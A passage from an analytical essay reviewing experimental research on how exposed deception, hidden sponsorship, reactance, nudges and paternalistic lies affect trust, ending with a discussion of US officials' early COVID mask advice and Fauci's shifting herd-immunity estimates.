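Eisend and colleagues also estimated how much each step contributed to the damage. Recognising content as advertising helped people remember the brand but made almost no difference to what they thought of it (a total effect of −0.02). Understanding that someone was trying to persuade them lowered their opinion of the brand much more (−0.33). So people seem to mind the motive more than the format. These estimates are based on correlations, though, so people who already disliked a brand may have been quicker to see a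 motive.

### Resisting pressure

Reactance is anger and counter-arguing provoked by a perceived threat to one's freedom to choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. According to *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, a handbook chapter, he assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things and are often motivated to restore a freedom when something threatens or removes it. A message can be such a threat, and a person who feels this motivation then acts on it.

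People who feel that a message threatens their freedom may reject the advice, think worse of the person who gave it, or find the forbidden option more attractive. They may also do the opposite of what the message asked, which researchers call a boomerang effect. Reactance theory predicts a stronger reaction when the freedom matters more to them, so an order to wear a mask all day should provoke more reactance than an order to wear one in a lift.

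For many years researchers had no good measure of reactance as a motivational state, so they inferred it from the behaviour that followed. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen (2005) proposed measuring it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message. A 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains, covering 20 studies and 4,942 participants, supported this approach.

In a typical experiment, one group reads a message with commanding language, such as "you must", and another reads one with softer words, such as "consider". *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Commanding language increased anger (a correlation of 0.21, from 28 effect sizes) and negative thoughts (0.17, from 25). Angrier people were less persuaded (−0.23, from 42), as were people with more negative thoughts (−0.18, from 39). The effects of commanding language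 varied with the medium and with how repetitive the recommended behaviour was. Stressing the gains from following advice rather than the losses from ignoring it made no significant difference.

Multiplying the two correlations for anger gives a rough idea of how much persuasion the harsher wording costs by making people angry:

0.21 × −0.23 = −0.05

That is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect may be even smaller, because people who already disagreed with a message would probably be angrier and harder to persuade however it was worded.

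Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Their results broadly supported the theory but varied a lot between studies, partly with participants' age and gender and the type of sample. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but fairly weak, and may be stronger among men. Adding more forceful phrases to a message did not reliably make people react more strongly. Ma and colleagues left out prosocial behaviour such as organ donation, so their findings may not apply to advice like the mask official's, where following it meant giving something up for others.

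People can resent a message without moving away from its conclusion. Such movement, called the boomerang effect, is harder to find than plain resistance. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) looked for it by telling people how widely scientists agree about climate change. They concluded that these messages may cause reactance among conservatives, but found no meta-analytic evidence that the messages backfire.

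Reactance experiments mostly study open pressure, so it isn't obvious how far they apply to exposed deception. A person who doesn't know that someone is steering him feels no threat to his freedom at the time. When he finds out, he may feel that someone made a decision for him, as happens in a paternalistic lie. By then it may be too late to choose differently, and the only freedom he can still assert is to ignore the deceiver's next piece of advice.

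Anger after an exposure can have causes other than reactance. Experimenters have produced the same mixture of anger and negative thoughts with insults and poor arguments, neither of which involves a command. People who find out that an official lied might be angry about losing a choice, which would be reactance, or about the lie itself. An official who wants to repair the damage needs to know which. If people resent losing the choice, giving them the facts and letting them decide next time should help, but if they resent the lie, gentler wording will do little.

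### When a hidden sponsor comes to light

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, followed the same people through a deceptive campaign and its exposure. A front group is an organisation that companies set up or fund so that they can campaign without showing who they are. Its name often suggests the opposite of its aims. The researchers chose three real organisations that they classed as front groups and one real sponsor of each:

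- The National Wetlands Coalition, which opposed federal limits on developing wetlands. Its sponsors included Exxon-Mobil.
- Citizens for Better Medicare, which opposed federal control of prescription drug prices. Its sponsors included the drug company Merck.
- Keep America Beautiful, which promoted education and voluntary clean-ups and opposed regulation to reduce litter. Its sponsors included Pepsi-Cola.

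The participants were 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest, and the experiment took four weeks. In the first week, the students gave their views on the three issues. The researchers then assigned each student to an issue on which that student favoured government action. The students also rated the front group and the sponsor. In the second week, some read a warning about front groups in general, and the others read an unrelated article about swearing in politics. In the third week, they all read a press release from the front group, based on material from its website. In the fourth, they read a news story that revealed the group's real aims and named the sponsor.

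The ratings run from 1 to 7. "Image" covers whether an organisation seems well managed, innovative and successful. "Reputation" includes whether it seems honest, and "credibility" includes whether it seems trustworthy.

| Rating | At the start | After the campaign | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Front group: image | 4.26 | 4.52 | 4.31 |
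| Front group: reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Front group: credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Sponsor: image | 5.25 | 5.36 | 5.19 |
| Sponsor: reputation | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |
| Sponsor: credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The campaign had a modest effect. One press release lowered support for government action by about a quarter of a point and improved the front group's standing. It did not significantly help the sponsor, because nobody knew there was one. After the exposure, the front group's credibility fell by almost a full point, to well below where it had started. The sponsor, which had hidden its identity to influence the issue, lost about half a point compared with the start, leaving its reputation worse than if it had stayed out.

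Neither organisation's image fell significantly below its original level. The students still thought Exxon-Mobil and the others were well run, but trusted them less. This fits the distinction between competence and integrity in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so a poll that measures only perceived effectiveness could miss most of the damage.

The effect on opinion is less clear than it looks in the table. Overall, support for government action returned nearly to its original level, and Pfau and colleagues conclude that exposure completely cancels a front group's influence. But 116 of the 204 students had read the warning two weeks earlier, and most real audiences get no such warning. Among the 88 who had not read it, support fell from 5.51 to 5.13 after the campaign and recovered only to 5.27, a little over a third of what it had lost. Among those who had, it fell from 5.62 to 5.45 and then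 rose to 5.70. Pfau and colleagues did not test whether the unwarned group's shortfall could be due to chance, and the group was small, but their averages give little support to the idea that exposure undoes all the effects of a deceptive campaign.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the deception. Everybody read the exposure, so nobody knows how ratings would have changed without it, and some of the press release's effect may have worn off in a week. More importantly, the news story told students that a company was working against a policy they supported. Some of them would have thought less of Merck even if it had campaigned openly against price controls. The study had no comparison group that saw the same arguments under the sponsor's own name, so it can't show how much of the fall in ratings was due to the disguise.

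Two other features probably exaggerate the effects, as Pfau and colleagues acknowledge. Students' political opinions tend to be less stable than those of older people. The researchers also had them read each text, whereas most people would skim or miss a story about a wetlands coalition. These sponsors were protecting their profits, so the damage they suffered may be a poor guide to what happens to a campaigner who hid her backers for a good cause.

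The warning was an attempt at inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened form of an argument so that they can resist the full version later. It protected opinions a little but had no significant effect on what students thought of the front group. *Building Resistance to Front Group Stealth*, a later experiment on the same problem, notes that Robertson and colleagues (2010) did not find that inoculation produced resistance, so even the small benefit is uncertain.

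### Being told in advance and finding out afterwards

The advertising experiments suggest that timing matters a lot. Eisend and colleagues compared notices that appeared before, during and after the sponsored content. The pooled correlation between disclosure and credibility was −0.06 for notices before the content, 0.00 for notices during it and −0.42 for notices afterwards. The last figure converts to a gap of 0.93 standard deviations, which means that a typical reader who never learned of the sponsorship would find the content more credible than about 82% of those who learned of it afterwards. People's opinion of the brand followed a similar pattern, with a correlation of −0.35 for late notices and −0.05 for earlier ones.

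People who got a late notice reacted much more strongly than others to learning that the content was meant to persuade them, even though their understanding of this rose by about as much (0.28 compared with 0.25 for other people). The comparison is limited because only five effect sizes came from late notices.

Friestad and Wright's model offers an explanation. A reader who knows about the sponsor from the start can discount the claims as she reads. One who finds out later has already accepted some of them and has to reinterpret them, a "change in meaning" that Eisend and colleagues connect with feelings of deception. Her discovery is also evidence that the source concealed its interest, whereas telling her in advance would have been a sign of openness.

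Results on the wording of notices support the same conclusion. Notices that used the word "advertising" were much better at getting people to recognise the advertising, with a correlation of 0.42 compared with 0.20 for other notices. Yet their correlation with credibility was 0.01, compared with −0.15 for the others. The explicit wording doesn't seem to have reduced credibility, though only six of the 82 credibility effects came from such notices.

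The timing result also needs some caution. Only 15 of the credibility effects come from late notices, and the experiments behind them may have differed from the rest in other ways. American samples, for example, showed a much larger loss of credibility than others did (−0.23 compared with −0.03). Eisend and colleagues tested each factor separately, so their analysis can't show whether nationality explains some of the apparent effect of timing. On the other hand, a line in the closing credits is a mild way to find out about a sponsor. Someone who learns of a deception from a hostile newspaper, months after acting on it, might well react more strongly.

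A common reason for hiding persuasion is that people resist when they can see it coming. But the anger that commanding language provokes reduces persuasion by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the estimate is even roughly right, discovery afterwards reduces credibility by around nine times as much. These are different outcomes from different experiments, and a persuader who is never caught avoids the loss of credibility. Still, a campaigner who hides her intentions to avoid resistance risks a much larger loss to avoid a small and fairly certain one, most of which she could also avoid by choosing gentler words.

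### Persuasion that works even when people know about it

Sponsorship notices lowered credibility and people's opinion of the brand but had almost no effect on their intention to buy or act. Experiments on nudges have found that disclosing a nudge similarly has little effect on people's actual choices. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without forbidding anything, such as a form with one option already ticked. Critics have called nudges manipulative because they seem to work best when people don't notice them.

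In *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether a default still influences people who are told about it. They used hypothetical advance directives, the documents in which people say what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had a default option. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default continued to influence choices in both groups. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found something similar in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), where a default increased contributions to climate protection. Telling people that the default might influence them, or what it was for, did not significantly weaken its effect.

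Loewenstein and colleagues told some participants about the nudge only after they had chosen. These participants could then change their choice, but on the whole they didn't. This is consistent with the finding that late notices damage credibility, since a person can keep a choice and still think less of whoever steered her towards it. People's opinion of a health agency may matter more to it than the choice they make, because the agency will need them to listen again. But these participants learned about the nudge from the experimenters, in neutral terms, and had little reason to feel wronged.

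Labeling a message as AI-written can also leave it just as persuasive. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved. Participants who saw the AI label knew about the AI when they read the text, whereas people who discover it later can complain that they weren't told.

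Defaults and arguments may still work after people learn about them because neither depends much on trust in the person behind them. Someone may leave a box ticked because changing it is a nuisance or because she has no firm preference, and both reasons remain after she learns why the box was ticked. A reader can judge an argument about paying college athletes without knowing who wrote it. But most people could not test masks themselves and had to take the mask official's word for her advice, so once they learned that she hadn't believed it, they had no other reason to accept it.

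## Whether a good motive reduces the loss

Most of the liars in the experiments described so far lied for their own benefit. The partner in the trust game wanted the participants' money, and the companies behind the front groups were protecting their profits. If people object mainly to selfishness, a campaigner who misled them for their own good might lose much less trust. Some experiments even suggest that a well-meaning liar can gain trust.

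### Liars who earn more trust than truth-tellers

Levine and Schweitzer's first study used their coin-flip game, in which a lie costs the Sender 25 cents and gives the Receiver $1. The study had 121 people recruited online play the Receiver. Each read the Sender's message and named a side of the coin, and 89% named the side in the message. The researchers then revealed what the Sender had known, including the result of the flip and the payoffs. Some participants learned that he had lied at his own expense, while others learned that he had told a truth likely to leave them with nothing.

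Everyone then played a trust game with the same Sender. They could keep $1 or pass it to him, in which case it became $3 and he could return half or keep it all. Of the people he had lied to, 56% passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those he had told the truth. The people he had lied to had noticed the lie, and rated him as much more deceptive than the others did (5.37 compared with 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 7).

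Gratitude could explain this, so in the next study 257 participants instead learned how their partner had treated somebody else. They were still more likely to pass money to a partner who had lied to help a stranger (39%) than to one who had told a selfish truth (21%).

A third study, with 293 participants, tested whether a liar has to make a sacrifice to be trusted. When the lie cost the Sender nothing, 69% trusted the liar and 37% the truth-teller. When the lie also earned him 25 cents, the figures were 59% and 36%. The gap between the two kinds of lie was small enough to be due to chance. Campaigners usually gain something if their campaign succeeds, such as a salary or a reputation. This result suggests that the gain need not cancel the credit for helping, at least when nobody disputes that they helped.

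But in all three studies the truth hurt the Receiver, so the truth-tellers also looked unkind. Levine and Schweitzer ran two more studies to separate lying from intention. They reversed the payoffs for half the participants, so that the truth helped the Receiver and the lie helped the Sender. One of these studies also included people who did not learn what the Sender had done. The table shows how many passed their money.

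| What the Sender had done | 312 participants | 974 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Told a truth that helped the Receiver | 47% | 66% |
| Told a lie that helped the Receiver | 48% | 71% |
| Told a selfish truth | 26% | 28% |
| Told a selfish lie | 24% | 22% |
| Unknown | – | 47% |

Trust depended heavily on the Sender's intentions and hardly at all on whether the Sender had lied. In the larger study, trust was 22 percentage points higher when participants knew the Sender had been helpful than when they knew nothing about the Sender, and 22 points lower when they knew the Sender had been selfish. This is the best evidence that people still trust a liar whose motive was good.

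The evidence in favor of telling the lie is weaker. A Sender who helped by telling the truth earned about as much trust as one who helped by lying, so an official who can pursue the same good purpose honestly has no trust to gain by deceiving people. In the smaller study, participants said they trusted liars a little less than truth-tellers (3.05 versus 3.46), although they passed money to both equally often. The larger study found no such difference between kind liars and kind truth-tellers.

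In *Are liars ethical* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014), 196 people judged a Sender who had told either a lie that helped his partner or a selfish truth. They rated the liar as less honest than the truth-teller (3.50 compared with 5.06) but more moral (5.03 compared with 4.30). So when judging his morality, they gave more weight to his kindness than to his dishonesty.

In a second experiment in that paper, a computer sometimes replaced the Sender's message with the opposite one, so that a lie meant to help did no good. This made no difference to how moral people thought the Sender was. Overall, people rated liars about a point lower than truth-tellers (3.97 compared with 4.98), and the gap was much the same for kind and selfish Senders.

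In a third experiment, some of the lies could not help anyone. People rated a Sender who told one of these lies as less moral than one who told the truth (3.62 compared with 4.64). When the lie helped the Receiver, they rated the liar as more moral than the truth-teller (4.88 compared with 3.90). People seem to count a lie against someone unless they can see what good it was meant to do.

### Kindness and credibility

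The trust game did not show whether people would believe what a well-meaning liar told them next, so Levine and Schweitzer used their other game, Rely-or-Verify.

The Blue player has to say whether the amount of money in a jar of coins is odd or even. The Red player knows the answer and sends a message, which may be false. Blue can rely on the message or pay 50 cents to learn the truth. The payoffs are:

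| | Blue relies | Blue verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Red's message is accurate | Blue $1.50, Red $0.75 | Blue $1.00, Red $0.50 |
| Red's message is false | Blue $0, Red $1.50 | Blue $1.00, Red $0 |

If Blue thinks the message has probability *p* of being accurate, relying on it is worth 1.5*p* dollars on average, while verifying is always worth $1. Relying is worth more than verifying only if *p* is above 2/3. Red earns most from a false message that Blue relies on, but gets nothing if Blue checks it. If both players were perfectly calculating and indifferent to risk, Blue would rely on the message 40% of the time, the rate at which Red earns the same on average from lying as from telling the truth.

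In the main study, 457 participants saw how their partner had behaved in four coin-flip games with four other people. Some saw a partner who had lied every time, which raised each person's payoff from 25 cents to $1. Others saw a partner who had told the truth every time, even when it left both players worse off. Participants then played either the trust game or Rely-or-Verify with that partner.

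| Participant's decision | Partner had lied to help | Partner had been honest |
|---|---|---|
| Passed money in the trust game | 57% | 40% |
| Relied on the message | 37% | 57% |

The same history made people more willing to trust the liar with their money but less willing to believe what he said. In Rely-or-Verify, an accurate message is also the kinder one, because it lets Blue earn the most. Participants could therefore have expected someone who had always helped his partners to help again by telling the truth, but they don't seem to have done so.

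Participants did not rely on the kind liar less than on a stranger, though. In a pilot study, 31% relied on a partner they knew nothing about, and the liar's 37% was not significantly different from that or from the 40% benchmark. The comparison is rough because the pilot used different participants. The liar lost the extra credibility that the honest partner had earned. But the honest partner had given unusually strong proof by telling the truth when it left him worse off, which few officials get the chance to do.

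A public warning depends on integrity-based trust. When a forecaster tells a town that the river will flood tonight, the residents need to know whether it will, not whether she would cheat them. If they believe she is willing to lie for their sake, they may suspect that she would announce a flood just to get them to safety. They would then discount her warning, because her kindness would make her like the indiscriminate source in the earlier example.

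Benevolence-based trust is still useful in public life, because people who think an agency means well may let it hold their medical records or give it emergency powers. They may also follow its advice without believing it, because checking is too much trouble. If verification in the game cost 75 cents instead of 50, relying on the message would be the better choice whenever it was more likely to be true than false. Health advice is harder to check than a message in the game, so people might keep following an agency's advice for some time after they begin to doubt it.

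### When the target might have chosen differently

Everyone prefers $1 to nothing, so nobody in these games could dispute that the lie was helpful. Lupoli and colleagues studied paternalistic lies, whose benefit is not certain, in seven studies with 2,260 participants.

They kept the coin flip but changed what the message decided. For some participants in the first study, a lie was likely to get them two tickets for a lottery instead of one. For others, it exchanged a lottery with a 50% chance of $1 for one with a 25% chance of $2.25, or the reverse. People in a pilot study had found these two lotteries equally attractive on average, so a Sender who lied to steer someone towards either of them was guessing what that person would like. Later studies used different choices, such as a gift card for McDonald's or Whole Foods, and $10 today or $30 in three months. The table gives the ratings of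 the Sender's moral character that Lupoli and his co-authors report, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Choice | Sender told the truth | Sender lied |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery ticket or two (first study) | 3.99 | 4.54 |
| Safer or riskier lottery | 4.94 | 3.62 |
| McDonald's or Whole Foods | 5.26 | 3.50 |
| One lottery ticket or two (third study) | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| $10 now or $30 later | 5.40 | 3.67 |

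When the benefit was open to dispute, lying lowered the ratings by 1.3 to 1.8 points. Lies whose benefit was certain raised the ratings by much smaller amounts, and neither increase was statistically significant by the usual standard. In the gift-card study, participants still thought badly of the Sender when he lied, even though the researchers had told them he would earn no bonus whatever happened, so he had no obvious selfish reason to lie.

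Lupoli and his co-authors found three beliefs that helped explain the low ratings. People who had received a paternalistic lie were less inclined to think the Sender meant to do what was best for them. They also felt he had violated their autonomy and misjudged what they wanted. These links are correlations, so a general dislike of the Sender may have produced some of the answers. But the results suggest that a good motive often fails to protect a paternalistic liar because people don't believe he had one.

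To test whether people resented the lie only because it got them the wrong prize, the researchers asked 223 people in advance whether they would prefer $10 at once or $30 in three months. Participants were less satisfied with their outcome after a lie than after the truth (4.65 compared with 5.49), and the difference was about as large among those who got the prize they had said they preferred. It looks like they resented having the choice imposed on them. Getting the preferred prize still mattered more than honesty did. An official who lied to bring about a policy that people like might therefore keep much of the public's support for it, but people would probably like the policy less than if she had told them the truth.

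Explaining the motive helped a little. In another study, some Senders added a personal message saying they were just trying to get the participant the outcome they thought the participant would want. Among people who had been lied to, the message raised the Sender's moral rating from 4.31 to 4.74, while honest Senders averaged 5.28. Participants could take away up to $10 of the Sender's possible bonus at no gain to themselves. They took an average of $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest Senders, and the explanation did not significantly change how much they took.

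Knowing the target's wishes beforehand did improve how people judged the liar. In one of the stories that Lupoli and his co-authors used, a dieter asks her friend Jill what to order at Jill's favourite restaurant. Jill says that her own favourite dish is the salad, when it is really the double cheeseburger. Across three such stories, participants rated the liar's character at 4.54 if the two people had already discussed what the target wanted and 3.99 if they had not. A doctor can ask a patient how much he wants to know about his prognosis. An agency could ask the public a similar question, such as whether it may withhold details of a security threat, but people's answers would vary, and it could not tell each person something different.

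### Truths that people could have used

People accept some lies even when the benefit is partly a matter of opinion. *Community standards of deception* (Levine, 2022) reports that they judge a lie by whether it prevents unnecessary harm. Chicago Booth's *Eight ways lying seen as moral*, a summary of the research, explains that this depends on how much pain the truth would cause and how useful it would be to the person in the long run. For example, a colleague whose suit fits badly needs to know while he is still at home and can change, but telling him two minutes before his presentation would only make him nervous.

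In one experiment, a manager has a list of people to lay off within the next month, and an employee on the list drops in to ask for news. Just under 23% of participants thought it acceptable for the manager to lie to her. The share rose to 52% when participants learned that she was getting married the next day. Answers were similar whether participants imagined themselves as the liar, the person lied to or an outsider. *Navigating the Tension Between Benevolence and Honesty*, a dissertation on prosocial lies, concludes that people often want others to deceive them when this protects them from harm, contrary to what philosophers have assumed.

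The health official's lie about masks fails this test. Her listeners could have used the truth to decide whether to wear a mask, sew one or stay at home, and she had no painful news to spare them. Her best defence is that the lie protected nurses, but none of these experiments includes a lie that puts the listener at risk to help somebody else.

Most deceptive campaigns would fail it too. Campaigners mislead the public to get people to do something, such as get vaccinated or support a law, and the truth about the risk is useful to anyone deciding whether to do it. Officials could more easily justify hiding a danger nobody could do anything about, but then they would have little reason to campaign.

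### When a protector causes harm

People may expect more of those who claim to protect them. *Betrayal aversion* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2003) examines cases where someone or something causes the harm it was supposed to prevent, such as a military leader who commits treason or an air bag that kills a driver. Participants wanted harsher punishment for a crime when the offender had a duty to protect against it.

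They also gave up safety to avoid possible betrayal. In one choice between two air bags, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying with the first. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the force of the air bag. The second was safer, but most people preferred the first. When the researchers replaced the extra risk with an equal one that did not come from the safety device, most people chose the safer option.

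If people react to institutions in the same way, an agency that presents itself as the public's protector could lose more trust than a company would when a deception is exposed. People might even turn to a less reliable source of advice because they did not feel betrayed by it. But Koehler and Gershoff studied crimes and faulty products rather than lies, and nobody in their examples was trying to help the victim. Their results suggest that a duty to protect makes a betrayal worse, but do not show how much a good intention would make up for it.

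### Researchers who deceive their participants

Psychologists regularly deceive people for a good cause and then tell them. Lupoli and his co-authors did so in the experiments above, in which participants thought they had a human partner but a computer played the Sender. According to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, ethics codes allow deception only when researchers have no feasible alternative, and require them to explain the deception afterwards.

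Experimental economists mostly forbid deceiving participants because they worry that people who have been deceived once will not believe the instructions next time. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested this worry in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*. They deceived some participants in one study, told them so, and later invited everyone to another. The deception affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved in the later games. The researchers concluded that the results gave qualified support to the economists' rule.

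Barrera and Simpson (2012) disagreed in *Much Ado About Deception*. They ran one experiment on people researchers had deceived directly and another on people with only indirect exposure to deception. They found no evidence in either that deception made the results of later experiments less valid.

These findings can be reconciled if some of the people who mind most stay away. An experiment that measures only participants' behaviour would then miss part of the damage. A health agency could make the same mistake by surveying only people who still read its advice. In online studies, participants can also close the browser before the explanation appears, so they may never learn that anyone deceived them.

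Research deception is about the most favourable case for a well-meaning deceiver, because the stakes are usually low, the deceiver confesses within the hour, and the participants hear the reason from the person who deceived them. Small effects on their later behaviour are therefore weak evidence that the public would forgive a deception with real consequences.

### From two players to a whole public

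A campaign's audience rarely agrees about whether the campaign does any good. Some people share its aims and may see an exposed lie as a help to everyone. Others have doubts, and to them the same lie is paternalistic at best. Lupoli and colleagues' ratings give a rough idea of how many people would have to agree for the lie to do no harm on average. Let *s* be the share who think the benefit is beyond dispute. In the first study, a lie raised the Sender's rating by 0.55 points when the benefit was certain and lowered it by 1.32 when it was not, so the two effects cancel out when

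0.55*s* = 1.32 × (1 − *s*)

This gives *s* = 0.71. The third study's figures, a gain of 0.20 and a loss of 1.73, give 0.90. The calculation is only illustrative, because both gains are statistically uncertain and a moral rating in a coin-flip game is very different from trust in a campaign. It is probably also too favourable to the campaign, because the lotteries were equally attractive on average, whereas a campaign's opponents think its success would make them worse off. If 71% to 90% of the public already agreed with the campaign's aims, it would have little need to mislead anyone, and the people it most wants to persuade are the least likely to accept its excuse.

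A campaign also speaks to the public many times. *Unconditional Honesty* (2023) addresses the apparent contradiction that people often excuse a particular lie that prevents harm but endorse honesty as a policy to follow at all times. People may excuse a friend who lies about a haircut, but they are more likely to hold an agency that issues advice every week to the policy of honesty, because they have to decide whether to believe its next statement as well as whether to forgive its last one.

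How the truth comes out also matters. Levine and Schweitzer's participants learned about the lie from a neutral experimenter, who showed them the payoffs that proved the liar's good intentions. Levine and Schweitzer acknowledge that motives are harder to judge outside the laboratory, and they cite a 2013 study by Wang and Murnighan in which some lies told to help others, such as a lie to a medical patient, seemed unkind and damaged trust.

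In politics, the public often learns of a deception from an opponent, who has an incentive to suggest a bad motive and leave out a good one. The opponent can usually point to a selfish motive, because campaigners have donors, careers and allies who benefit from the cause. A campaigner accused of exaggerating a danger to raise money has only her own word as evidence of why she lied.

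## Public health: changed advice and concealed reasons

Unlike the health official in the mask example, who knew that masks worked and told people otherwise, the American officials who gave similar advice in early 2020 may have believed what they said. Critics call the advice a noble lie, defenders call it an honest failure, and both can quote Anthony Fauci, the infectious disease expert who became the best-known scientist in the government's response to COVID-19. In a less famous episode that year, about how many Americans would need a vaccine, Fauci himself said that opinion polls had influenced the figures he gave the public.

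### The advice against masks

On February 29, 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. Mediaite's *Dr. Fauci Admits Feds Initially Misled About Face Masks* reproduces the tweet, in which he wrote that masks did not protect the general public and that whole communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them. On March 8, Anthony Fauci told *60 Minutes* that there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". According to CBS News' *March 2020* (2020), he explained that masks might block some droplets but gave less protection than people thought, and that wearers tended to touch their faces when adjusting their masks.

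Less than four weeks later, on April 3, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings. The CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* (2020) cited recent studies showing that many infected people had no symptoms and that others could pass on the virus before their symptoms began. Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends* quotes Adams defending the earlier advice as based on the best evidence available at the time.

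Fauci's later explanations are the main reason people came to see the changed mask advice as more than an ordinary revision. In June 2020 he told the news site TheStreet that masks had been in very short supply, and Mediaite's headline presented this as an admission that the government had misled people. Soon afterwards he told National Public Radio that the mixed message had been "well meant to allow masks to be available for health workers". He added that it had made the later message harder to get across, as WNYC's *Fauci: Mixed Messaging On Masks Set U.S. Public Health Response Back* reports.

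By October, Fauci was stressing the scientific evidence on masks. In CBS News' *Fauci admits administration has restricted his media appearances*, he says studies had shown that masks prevent infection, "contrary to what we thought", and that the shortage had ended because cloth coverings turned out to work.

He gave his fullest account to a House of Representatives subcommittee in January 2024. In the House Oversight Committee's *Fauci Part 2 Transcript* (2024), he lists three reasons for not supporting universal masking at first:

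- Health workers already faced a shortage of masks, or soon would, and a public rush to buy them would have made it worse.
- There was no good evidence that masks prevented infection outside hospitals.
- Officials did not fully appreciate how many of the people spreading the virus had no symptoms. He put the share at 50% to 60%.

He later told the subcommittee that all three hypotheses had proved false, so he had changed his mind. This account fits the second and third reasons well, but the first was about supplies. A shortage gives an official a reason to want people to stop buying masks whether or not masks work.

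### A lie or a mistake

Peter Sandman is a consultant who has advised companies, governments and campaigners on how to talk about risk for more than 40 years. In *Public Health Tells Noble Lies* (2022), he writes that Fauci discouraged masks only to save scarce supplies for health workers, not because he thought the advice was true.

Sandman considers this normal in public health. In the 1980s he volunteered for a state branch of the American Cancer Society, which was selling anti-smoking programmes to employers. The branch commissioned a study to show how much smokers cost their companies, but the study found that smokers saved their companies money by dying sooner after they retired. According to Sandman, the branch suppressed the result and kept telling companies they would save money. When he objected, he says, someone told him that health was a higher value than truth.

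His essay makes similar claims about the pandemic, though he mostly infers the motives. One of the better-supported examples is a February 2022 *New York Times* report that the CDC had left much of its COVID data unpublished, partly because it feared people would misinterpret the data.

Officials who told people that they didn't need masks could instead have been sincere, given the research available at the time. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* (Xiao, Shiu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 14 randomised trials of hand hygiene and face masks. Laboratory studies suggested that masks could help, but the trials did not show a substantial effect on the spread of influenza. The review appeared in a CDC journal in early February 2020, weeks before Adams's tweet.

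An email also supports this reading. In February 2020 Fauci wrote privately to Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, that the typical drugstore mask was not really effective in keeping out the virus. He had little reason to mislead her, since one traveller's mask would not affect hospital supplies. If he was giving her his real opinion, he believed his public statement a month later, and it was not a lie in the usual sense.

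The early advice against masks was still not candid. Finding no good evidence that masks help is different from finding good evidence that they don't, and Adams claimed the second in his tweet. Quillette's *Masking Uncertainty in Public Health*, an opinion piece, accepts that the early advice matched the research but faults officials for hiding how little the research could settle. The trials mainly concerned influenza, which might spread differently from the coronavirus, and they tested surgical masks rather than closer-fitting N95 respirators. Officials could have told people this, but they asserted that masks were ineffective and did not mention the trials.

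The appeal to save masks for hospitals then made people suspicious, because they wondered why nurses needed masks if masks didn't work. Surgical masks in hospitals protect patients' wounds from contamination and staff from splashes of bodily fluid. According to Quillette, officials never explained this, and many listeners naturally concluded that masks worked and that someone wanted them for other people.

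Quillette makes the same complaint about the reversal, saying that the CDC had no rigorous research on masks and COVID when it changed its advice and again did not say how uncertain it was. In a July 2020 interview, Fauci said that cloth and homemade masks were as good as masks from surgical suppliers. When the subcommittee raised the interview in 2024, he could not explain the claim and agreed that homemade masks probably protected people least. Quillette reports that a later trial in Bangladesh found 12% fewer cases with surgical masks and no reliable benefit from cloth ones, though other researchers have challenged the 12% figure.

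On this evidence, the officials' main fault was that they concealed uncertainty. The shortage gave them a motive to present a weak finding as a firm one, but nobody has shown that they privately believed the opposite of what they said. This differs from the CIA's fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan, where the intention to deceive is undisputed.

People may still conclude that officials lied, but they disagree about when. Those who believe that masks work will resent the March advice because it left them unprotected, while those who doubt that masks work may accept that advice and see the April recommendation as the deception. The two announcements can therefore reduce trust in officials among people with opposite views on masks.

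### The moving herd immunity threshold

A population reaches herd immunity when so many people are immune that an infection can no longer keep spreading. The usual formula for the share of people who need a vaccine is

share = (1 − 1/R) ÷ E

*R* is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune, and *E* is the vaccine's effectiveness at preventing infection. If *E* is 0.95, the formula gives 70% for an *R* of 3, 84% for an *R* of 5 and 90% for an *R* of 7. A scientist who was unsure of *R* could honestly give a wide range. The formula also assumes that people mix evenly and that immunity lasts, which adds to the uncertainty.

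Fauci's estimate of the herd immunity threshold rose during 2020. Earlier in the year he usually said 60% to 70%. In December, Harvard Gazette's *Fauci says herd immunity possible by fall, ‘normality’ by end of 2021* (2020) reported that he was saying 75% to 80%. He explained the increase in a *New York Times* interview published on December 24, which the *Inquirer*'s *Fauci: Herd immunity could require nearly 90% to get coronavirus vaccine* summarises. When polls suggested that only half of Americans would take a vaccine, he had been saying 70% to 75%. When newer polls put the share at 60% or more, he thought he could "nudge this up a bit" and went to 80% or 85%. He believed the real range was 70% to 90%, but he said he was not going to say 90%.

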